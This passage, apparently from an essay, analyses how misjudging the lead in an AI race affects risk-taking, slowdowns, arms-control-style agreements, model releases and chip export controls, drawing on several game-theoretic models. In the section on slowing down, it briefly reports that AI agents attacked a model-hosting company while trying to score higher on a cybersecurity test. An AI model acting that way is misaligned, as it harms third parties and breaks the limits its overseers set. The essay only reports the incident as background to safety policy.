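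The follower can also misjudge the gap. The table shows who wins and the risk of disaster when each side acts on its own belief without seeing the other's choice. The true gap is still 0.2.

| | Follower believes 0.1 | Follower believes 0.2 | Follower believes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader believes 0.1** | Leader, 80% | Leader, 80% | Leader, 80% |
| **Leader believes 0.2** | Follower, 90% | Leader, 60% | Leader, 60% |
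| **Leader believes 0.3** | Follower, 90% | Follower, 80% | Follower, 70% |

None of these mistakes brings the risk below 60 percent. Only larger ones could, such as both sides believing that the gap is 0.5. The most dangerous mistake in the table is the follower believing that it is closer to the leader than it is. The follower then expects the leader to take very few precautions, takes even fewer itself, and often wins as a result.

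A gain that both teams share adds the same amount to both capabilities, so it doesn't change the gap and shouldn't affect anyone's precautions. But if the shared-circumstance effect makes both sides more confident, the leader may believe the gap is 0.3 and the follower may believe it is 0.1. The follower then wins with a 90 percent risk of disaster. After a shared setback, the leader may believe the gap is 0.1 and the follower may believe it is 0.3. The leader then wins with an 80 percent risk of disaster. In this example, both kinds of shared change make the race more dangerous, even though neither changes the actual gap.

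### When it is dangerous to know more about a rival

If mistakes are this dangerous, better information ought to help. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often does the opposite. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more a team's skill matters compared with its willingness to cut corners. They then calculated the average risk when teams know nobody's capability, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

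| Maximum capability μ and enmity e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. When all teams' capabilities are known to everyone, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close together. But when there is less enmity, as in the last row, this open information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

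The teams in this calculation lack information, but they know what they don't know and have the odds right, so the result doesn't show that nobody should correct a laboratory's false beliefs. For every combination of beliefs in the earlier table, telling both sides the true gap would lower the risk or leave it unchanged. Correcting a larger mistake can raise the risk if the race is closer than both sides thought. If both sides believed the gap was 0.5 when it was 0.2, the follower would win with a 50 percent risk, and learning the truth would raise the risk to 60 percent. If both believed the gap was 0.2 when it was 0.05, learning the truth would raise the risk from 80 percent to 90 percent.

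Emery-Xu and colleagues question another part of the model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the leader this chance of winning:

**P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × d))**

Here d is the leader's score minus the follower's, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. The winner is random when m is 0, while the higher score nearly always wins when m is very large, as in the original model. The overconfident leader that chose 0.6 against a follower at 0.2 ended up 0.2 points behind. It would still win about 45 percent of the time if m were 1 and 23 percent if m were 6, but almost never if m were 50.

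More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one simulation with high enmity, open information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, two states that knew they were evenly matched gained little by cutting corners and became more careful, while weak states that didn't know their rival's capability kept taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as researchers learn what it takes to succeed, which would make openness safer early on than near the end. Nobody has measured how decisive AI competition is.

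The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. It suggests that Khrushchev boasted about missiles because he hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up, but the Americans couldn't check and built more missiles. In the missile gap, however, the Americans were wrong about who was ahead, and the model doesn't allow for that mistake. Sputnik fits the model better, because the Soviet Union showed openly that it could launch a satellite, and the United States, which was close behind, launched its own within four months.

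Companies also have to find out whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. The firm expects each extra step to put it further ahead, so it continues for longer than a firm with no competitor would. The paper proves that two rational firms that see each other's decisions immediately will stop no later than this deluded firm. But if firms learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped.

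Faster news doesn't always help in the model. If the firms also doubt each other's rationality, a firm that will hear quickly about its rival's decision may prefer to wait and let the rival stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, while much more transparency makes an early stop possible again.

### When the follower gambles

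In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is always more dangerous than an unequal one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different conclusion by modeling a race that continues over time, as two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology with no risk, so waiting has a benefit that it lacks in the older model.

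Whether the follower waits depends on its chances. Suppose that deploying now gives it a probability w of winning and a probability d of causing a disaster, and that otherwise it loses. If it waits, it wins safely with probability p and otherwise loses. Stafford and colleagues count winning as 0, losing as −e and a disaster as −1. With those payoffs, gambling is better than waiting when:

**e × (w + d − p) > d**

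The model can be reduced to a single decision, in which a follower either gambles or waits. Suppose gambling gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 1 to the follower, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's win is worth 0.5 because the enmity between them is 0.5. Gambling is then worth 0.55 on average. A follower that thinks it can't win by waiting values waiting at 0.5, so it gambles. One that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of catching up values waiting at 0.6, so it waits. If its technology is so poor that gambling has only a 2 percent chance of winning, it waits even when it has no hope of catching up, because gambling would risk a disaster for almost no chance of winning.

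The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows the same pattern. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds back until it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up.

A capable follower that overestimates the leader's lead may therefore take a gamble it would have avoided had it known the truth. Leaders thus have a reason not to exaggerate their lead. Altman's remark that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI might discourage a small start-up, but a well-funded hostile government might respond by taking more risks.

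Making a technology safer can also lead states to deploy it too early. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Reducing the danger from 21 percent to 16 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would deploy instead of waiting. A follower that wrongly believes its technology has become safer would also deploy, even though the danger hasn't fallen.

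Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who competed in pairs. In every round, each player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

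People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, though the researchers had expected them to. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The other player's behavior mattered more. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had made one. Players also tended to take fewer risks when ahead and more when behind.

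The effect of position is the weaker finding. The researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. And since the players knew their true positions, the experiment can't show how people behave when they are wrong about who is ahead.

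### Slow down, speed up, sabotage or negotiate

A leader that overestimates its lead has less reason to hurry. It may spend longer on testing or give its safety researchers more computers, which is good for safety as long as the lead is long enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leader that slows down can be overtaken. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states are unequal and the follower isn't frightened enough of a catastrophe, the leader pauses and the follower uses the opportunity to overtake it. If the leader has overestimated the gap, the follower has a better chance of overtaking than the leader expected.

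Overconfidence can also make the leader refuse an agreement, because it sees no need to give anything up. A leader that underestimates its lead is more likely to speed up. Roussel and colleagues find that states tend to race when they are almost level, because each fears the other will get there first. If the leader wrongly believes the follower is almost level, it will behave the same way, and a follower that sees it hurrying may hurry too.

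A follower that overestimates the leader's lead might give up, which reduces the danger, or gamble, which increases it. It might also attack the leader's programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state that can't keep pace in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's work, and might even risk war if it thinks that work threatens its own existence. An exaggerated lead therefore makes the leader a more tempting target for sabotage.

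A follower that underestimates the leader's lead expects to win, so it has less reason to sabotage or negotiate. It is more likely to cut corners because it believes a small extra effort will be enough.

Disagreement about the gap can make it difficult to agree not to race. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the follower thinks its own chance is 40 percent. Each wants a deal worth at least as much as it expects from racing, so before counting the losses from racing, together they want 120 percent of the prize. A deal is possible only if they expect racing to waste at least a sixth of that total. If both underestimated their chances, they would together want less than the whole prize, and a deal would be easier to reach.

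*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the follower promises not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range. If one state misjudges the gap, the two could therefore miss a workable bargain or sign one that collapses once the real gap becomes known.

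### Deciding what to give away

A company's view of its lead also affects whether it publishes its models. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats this decision as a game in which each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor. A developer can open everything, nothing, or a part, such as the weights without the training data. Opening a model lets the developer gain from outside contributors and a better reputation, but its competitors gain as well.

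In the simplest version, a developer should open its model if doing so helps it more than it helps its best competitor. Followers meet this condition more easily because the leader learns little from their models, while they may gain a lot from outside help. This fits the pattern in 2026, when the companies with the strongest models kept their weights private and many of those behind them released theirs.

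A company's choice to open its model is very sensitive to errors about its competitors, because the release can change which competitor is in second place. Suppose company A is at 100 points, B is at 90, and A believes C is at 85. Opening A's model would give A 4 points, B 1 point and C 8. A expects C to become its best competitor at 93 points, so it opens the model to extend its lead from 10 points to 11. But if A has underestimated C by 4 points, C rises from 89 to 97 and A's lead shrinks to 7.

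The game leaves out safety altogether, so it can't show whether a mistaken release is dangerous, only whether it is bad for the company.

### The fear of a closing window

Each side can misjudge how the gap will change, as well as how large it is today. Even a leader that is far ahead has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts if it expects its competitor to overtake it.

Suppose the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can deploy now with a safety level of 0.6, or wait a year until safety research has raised it to 0.9 for both sides. Deploying now is worth 0.6. With an enmity of 1, waiting is worth 0.9 times the leader's chance of still being ahead, so the leader should wait only if that chance is above two-thirds. With an enmity of 0.5, a chance above one-third is enough, because the leader loses less if a careful rival wins.

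Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader has an 80 percent chance of staying ahead but thinks the chance is only 50 percent. It deploys at once and accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster. If it had known the true chance, it would have waited, and the risk would have been 10 percent.

The way people measure AI progress makes this mistake easy. A follower's measured lag drops just after each surprising release, so an official who checks it only then may see a downward trend that isn't there. Anyone who believed the straight-line trend that Dborin tested would have thought in mid-2026 that open-weight models were only a few months from catching up.

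The follower may also fear that it is running out of time. It may expect the leader's AI systems to soon speed up research so much that nobody else can catch up, which would make gambling or sabotage now look better than certain defeat later. If the leader thinks the gap is about to close and the follower thinks it is about to become permanent, at least one of them is wrong, but both have a reason to act immediately.

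Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that fear of a rival's AI could lead to war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count aircraft and missiles, so two states may both think they would win a conflict. A state might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think countermeasures would defeat even a very advanced AI, and that others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Even if those scholars are right, a government could still act on a mistaken fear in a crisis.

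Stafford and colleagues find a similar incentive even without any hostile plan. If the follower is about to deploy something dangerous, the leader may deploy first to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. They compare this to a preventive attack. A leader that wrongly believed the follower was about to deploy something dangerous could cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

### One winner, a fixed prize and a single decision-maker

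Much of the danger in these models comes from the assumption that one side wins everything. Competition between AI companies hasn't worked that way so far. OpenAI and Anthropic release new leading models every couple of months, and the company that falls behind keeps most of its customers and tries again. Losing a round is unpleasant but bearable, which corresponds to low enmity in the models. If the enmity in the first example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the leader could take complete precautions with the same gap. Believing that the gap was 0.3 would then do no harm, because the leader would already be as careful as possible.

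People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly would reply that we can learn little about the last round from the earlier ones. They may be right. If so, a competitor's belief about whether there will be a last round matters as much as its belief about the size of the gap. Two laboratories that agree about who is ahead could behave very differently if only one of them expects a last round.

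*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a fixed prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on how far the better model is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race, and if it is high, they can hold back together. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to. A firm can then be right about the gap between the firms and still do harm by misjudging its rival's intentions.

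Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model. If one firm secretly develops at full speed while its rival develops only as fast as safety research advances, the first firm's hidden lead is L × (1 − g), where L is the time before the rival can see what the firm has built and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If g is one half and L is six months, the firm gains three months' worth of development before anyone can respond. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show that companies keep strong models private for months, though the delay is probably shorter than six months in most cases.

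Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, since a losing state may run dangerous tests too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous. Each side takes fewer precautions because part of the benefit now goes to its rival. If states don't know their own capabilities, the enmity between them is 0.5, and both sides' precautions count equally, each state takes a quarter fewer precautions than when only the winner's count, unless it was already as careful as possible.

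Most of these models have two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states, but argues that its main result would still hold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the danger, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. Stafford and colleagues find that a race among three competitors is sometimes safer with two leaders and one follower than with a single leader or a three-way tie. Adding competitors also gives each one more rivals whose positions it can misjudge.

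Finally, these models assume that each side has a single belief about the gap. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government can interpret the same uncertainty differently. In August 1960 the US Air Force forecast four times as many Soviet missiles for the following year as the Army and Navy did. It makes little sense to attribute one belief to the United States when its services disagreed this much. The government's decision could depend on which service had more influence, so a rival trying to predict that decision would need to know about the disagreement as well as the estimates.

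A company's researchers may think a competitor is two months behind while its sales staff tell customers the competitor is a year behind. If the chief executive hears mostly from the sales staff, the company may delay a release that its researchers would have hurried. An outsider who knew what the researchers believed would then predict the company's decision incorrectly.

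## Policies that depend on how long the lead is

A government has to choose a policy even when its agencies disagree about its lead, and the right choice may depend on whether the lead is two, six or twelve months. In 2026 Americans argued about three such choices: whether AI developers should slow down for safety, whether they should release their models' weights, and whether Washington should restrict chip exports and Chinese open-weight models.

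### Slowing down for safety

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

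On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, because none was good enough at making AI share human values or at monitoring it. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He saw building defences against other people's AI as the strongest reason to continue quickly.

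About a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. Critics think a slowdown would help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

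Whether the United States could take the extra year alone depends on how quickly China would catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives a formula for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after T months:

**T = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ)**

L is the follower's lag in months and κ is its research capacity as a share of the leader's. The growth rate γ is about 0.058 a month, which doubles research capacity every year. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a κ of about 0.32. The formula gives these catch-up times:

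| Lag when the leader stops | Follower has a tenth of the leader's compute | Follower has equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 11.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 16.4 months | 7.0 months |

With a tenfold advantage in compute, a leader that is 12 months ahead could stop for a year and still be in front. One that is six months ahead would lose its lead shortly before the year ended, and one that is two months ahead would lose it in about five months. If compute were equal, none of them could stop for a year and stay ahead. A government that believed it was 12 months ahead when it was only two months ahead could plan a year's pause and lose its lead before the pause was half over.

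A real follower also copies the leader, which makes its progress harder to predict. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. Because copying slows as the gap closes, the follower needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. Gan calculated the 81 percent from the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

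This share matters even more if the leader slows down without stopping, which is what Amodei means by pacing. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full pace, for the same capability and date. A leader that kept going at 13 percent of its full pace or more would never lose its lead, although the lead would shrink. But if Chinese companies owe more of their progress to their own research than Gan assumes, the leader would have to move much faster to stay ahead.

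The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan estimates an 80 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months at the start while continuing its safety research. Capping the leader's monthly risk would raise the overall risk to 97 percent, because the cap would slow the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and they assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause only lowers the risk from 99 percent to 94.

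The lead between American companies is often too short for any of them to slow down alone. New leading models arrive so often that a company that waited two months would probably lose first place. This is why Axios called the slowdown a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to be the only one. Amodei's second step addresses this, though he warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

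### An agreement with a time limit

If both countries agreed to stop developing more capable AI and complied, neither would lose ground, but each might be tempted to continue in secret. Gan asks how long such an agreement could last. Inspectors look for secret programmes and make m findings a month on average, so their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the payoffs Gan chose, a country has no reason to cheat if this chance is at least 32 percent. But inspections are expensive, and neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance, so the agreement works only while a cheat would need at least that long to catch up.

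The time the follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep buying chips. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The agreement therefore stops working after about 19 months. An official who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no warning, because the capability gap would not have changed.

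How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the initial lag. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no copying, Gan's formula gives the following results:

- With a two-month lag, the agreement can't work even on the first day.
- With a six-month lag, it works for about 11 months.
- With a 12-month lag, it works for about 20 months.

If the two countries had equal compute, even a 12-month lag would sustain an agreement for less than a month. A leader that mistook a six-month lag for a 12-month one might sign a 20-month agreement that its rival would have reason to break after 11 months.

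Negotiators can make the agreement last longer. In the main example, halving the cost of inspections makes it last almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model, and Gan acknowledges that the values that produce them are not based on evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would matter much less if the model counted only who builds that AI first.

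### Releasing or withholding a model

A laboratory that withholds a dangerous model hopes to keep it from attackers while defenders prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding may delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence agency can steal the weights, distil the model or use a rival's, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software often can't.

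Commey assumes that each group has a constant monthly chance of obtaining a good enough substitute for the withheld model. If the average wait is 1/λ, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after time t is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that the group would gain, on average, if the laboratory released it. In Commey's baseline, capable attackers wait about 13 months and defenders about 17, so withholding the model gives attackers an advantage.

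A laboratory could instead give selected defenders early access and release the model to everyone later. This gives the defenders a head start only if they finish installing their protections before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need 1/μ on average and the early access lasts for τ, the chance of success is:

**P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

To see how the lead affects both choices, suppose the attackers belong to a rival state and their average wait equals the laboratory's lead over it. The table assumes that selected defenders need two months on average and have three months of early access.

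| Average wait for capable attackers | Attackers without a substitute after six months | Chance that early access gives defenders a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5% | 48% |
| 6 months | 37% | 65% |
| 12 months | 61% | 71% |

If other defenders wait an average of 17 months for a substitute, 70 percent of them would still lack one after six months. With a two-month lead, withholding the model would therefore keep it from most defenders but from hardly any of these attackers. With a 12-month lead, it would keep the model from most of both groups.

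A laboratory with a short lead can still have reasons not to publish everything. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, who have almost no way to get a substitute and would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. The laboratory also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Commey compares early access, hosted access and two kinds of open release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The results depend strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

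Assuming a constant monthly chance suits theft, which could happen on any day. It suits a rival's own research less well, because a developer 12 months behind is unlikely to catch up next week. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But if Moonshot releases an equally capable model, both get it on the same day, and withholding the laboratory's own model loses most of its effect. A laboratory should therefore consider the lag of the best open-weight model separately from that of its closest competitor.

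### Chip controls and the argument over a durable lead

Supporters of export controls argue that the United States can preserve its lead if it chooses to. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026, argued that America's main task was to avoid wasting its advantage or making it easier for China to catch up. A set of recommendations that the think tank IFP helped produce also favours a longer lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

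How much time controls would add is less clear. If they cut the follower's compute by a fifth, its own research would slow by about a tenth under Gan's assumptions. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower would then need an extra 0.2 months to catch up if the leader is two months ahead, 0.7 months if it is six months ahead and 1.3 months if it is 12 months ahead. Controls add more time when the lead is long because the follower has further to go at the slower speed. With tenfold yearly growth, the formula lead = log(R)/log(g) instead gives about 1.2 extra months whatever the initial lead.

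Both results suggest that modest cuts delay the follower only slightly, and that controls must create a large shortage to have much effect. Gan also finds that stopping leaks may help more. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. This ranking depends on the assumption that followers mostly copy.

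In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that no durable lead exists, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He mainly criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the idea that a country should drop its safety rules to stay ahead. He thinks it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months.

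The fall from nine percent to two in Abiri's figures doesn't show that export controls fail. A percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has barely changed, although followers keep matching one leading model after another. A country can therefore stay ahead for years even if it loses each particular advantage within months, and export controls are meant to preserve that continuing lead.

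His argument against dropping safety rules holds up better against this reply. Suppose a safety rule delays American models by one month. With a 12-month lead, the country can easily accept the delay. With a two-month lead, it would lose half its advantage, but that advantage was small to begin with. Whether the rule is worthwhile then depends on how much one month matters, which is the real disagreement between the two sides. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly may think that a one-month lead could be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

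ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's belief in the need for a commanding lead to religious dogma. Amodei has since combined that belief with support for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the United States should cooperate with China on safety and keep its export controls. If the controls lengthen the lead, the United States can slow down for longer without losing it. But they might also make China less willing to sign an agreement, or push it to make its own chips sooner.

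### Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Officials in Washington were wondering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on." Estimates of K3's lag ranged up to five months, so a rule that assumed a lead of only weeks would have relied on a doubtful figure.

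On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The Record reported that month, in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", that the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

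Such a ban would do little to preserve a lead in capability. An American company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own computers doesn't give Moonshot money or chips, although Moonshot may benefit from a wider reputation and from other people's improvements. The ban would also deprive American developers of a model they could learn from. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so a company that needed its own copy of the weights would have to use a less capable model.

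The effect of a ban therefore depends on the gap between Chinese and American open-weight models, which is not the gap that usually makes headlines. If Chinese open-weight models were only two months behind the best closed models and American ones were five, a ban would deprive many companies of something useful. If Chinese models were 12 months behind, few companies would want them, so a ban would have little effect. The security concern applies however far behind the models are. A model that is a year behind could still contain a hidden flaw, and it would be just as hard to remove from a power company's software.

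### Improving an estimate without helping a rival

Most ways of improving these estimates require someone to reveal information. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's own model includes only the financial cost of inspections. In some of the race models, information can also make a close race more dangerous.

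**Joint evaluations** would let rivals work from the same results. American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they are allies. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. In the imaginary war, giving people equal information about both sides removed the shared-circumstance effect. Shared tests should therefore help, though nobody has tried this with American and Chinese officials.

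If the two countries jointly tested only released models, each would reveal little that the other couldn't find out alone. The greater danger is that a developer would see private questions and train on them. To prevent this, each side could write half the questions and keep them secret until the day of the test. Testing unreleased models would give a much better estimate of the real lead, but each government would learn what the other was about to release. A joint hacking test could also show both militaries which attacks now work.

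Agreed limits could make some estimates of the lead unnecessary. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed "common limits" in November, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. It could keep that promise without knowing whether its nearest rival was two months behind or 12, although it might be tempted to break it if it thought a rival was catching up.

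The evidence is mixed on whether loss is a good measure. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would not have slowed OpenAI's reasoning models. Another is that publishing it gives competitors clues about a laboratory's methods. Laboratories could avoid this by giving their figures to a trusted auditor, who would announce only whether each laboratory had stayed within the limit.

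**Outside auditors** have the best evidence in their favour. METR's work inside Anthropic revealed a speed-up that many outsiders had underestimated. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and says it plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These organisations could check one another, but every additional person with access could leak a secret, by accident or when changing jobs.

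Access to redacted evidence doesn't remove all the uncertainty. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can't see this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that METR can't force a company to slow down. But penalties matter more for enforcing a limit than for finding out who is ahead. An auditor without the power to impose them can still correct a company's or government's estimate of its lead, as long as the auditor sees the evidence and can report honestly.

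**Scored forecasts** would make mistakes harder to forget. An agency could ask each analyst for the probability that a Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5.2 on a named test by a certain date. After that date, it would square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a model matched Fable and 0 if none did. An analyst who said 80 percent would score 0.04 if a model matched Fable and 0.64 if none did. Lower scores are better, and comparing them over many forecasts would show whose probabilities to trust. If its 1949 forecast had been scored this way, the CIA could not have judged it only by the earliest date it had given.

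Finding out how well this works for AI would take years, because few people have made scorable forecasts about the lead. Analysts might also improve only on familiar questions, as the trivia players did. Published forecasts could reveal what an agency knows about a foreign laboratory, or when a company expects to finish its next model. Forecasters could avoid this by leaving sealed predictions with an outsider and opening them a year later.

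In **reviews that start from the rival's position**, a team plans as if it worked for the follower. The team would assume it had Moonshot's estimated chips, staff and access to published methods, and would explain how it could match the leader within six months. In 1947 such a team might have asked why the Soviets wanted 30 tons of pure calcium a month, and looked harder for uranium that the CIA had missed.

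The evidence for these reviews is indirect. In the betting experiments, completing sentences about an opponent removed the difference in betting between easy and hard quizzes, but an intelligence agency works under very different conditions. The team could also misjudge its rival's goals, as American analysts did in 1961 when they used American criteria to estimate how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. Including people who have worked in the rival's country or industry would help, as would having a separate team argue that the rival isn't trying to catch up.

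Competitors learn nothing from a private review unless someone leaks it. A leak could be harmful, though, because if the review contains a convincing plan for catching up with the leader, the follower could use it too.
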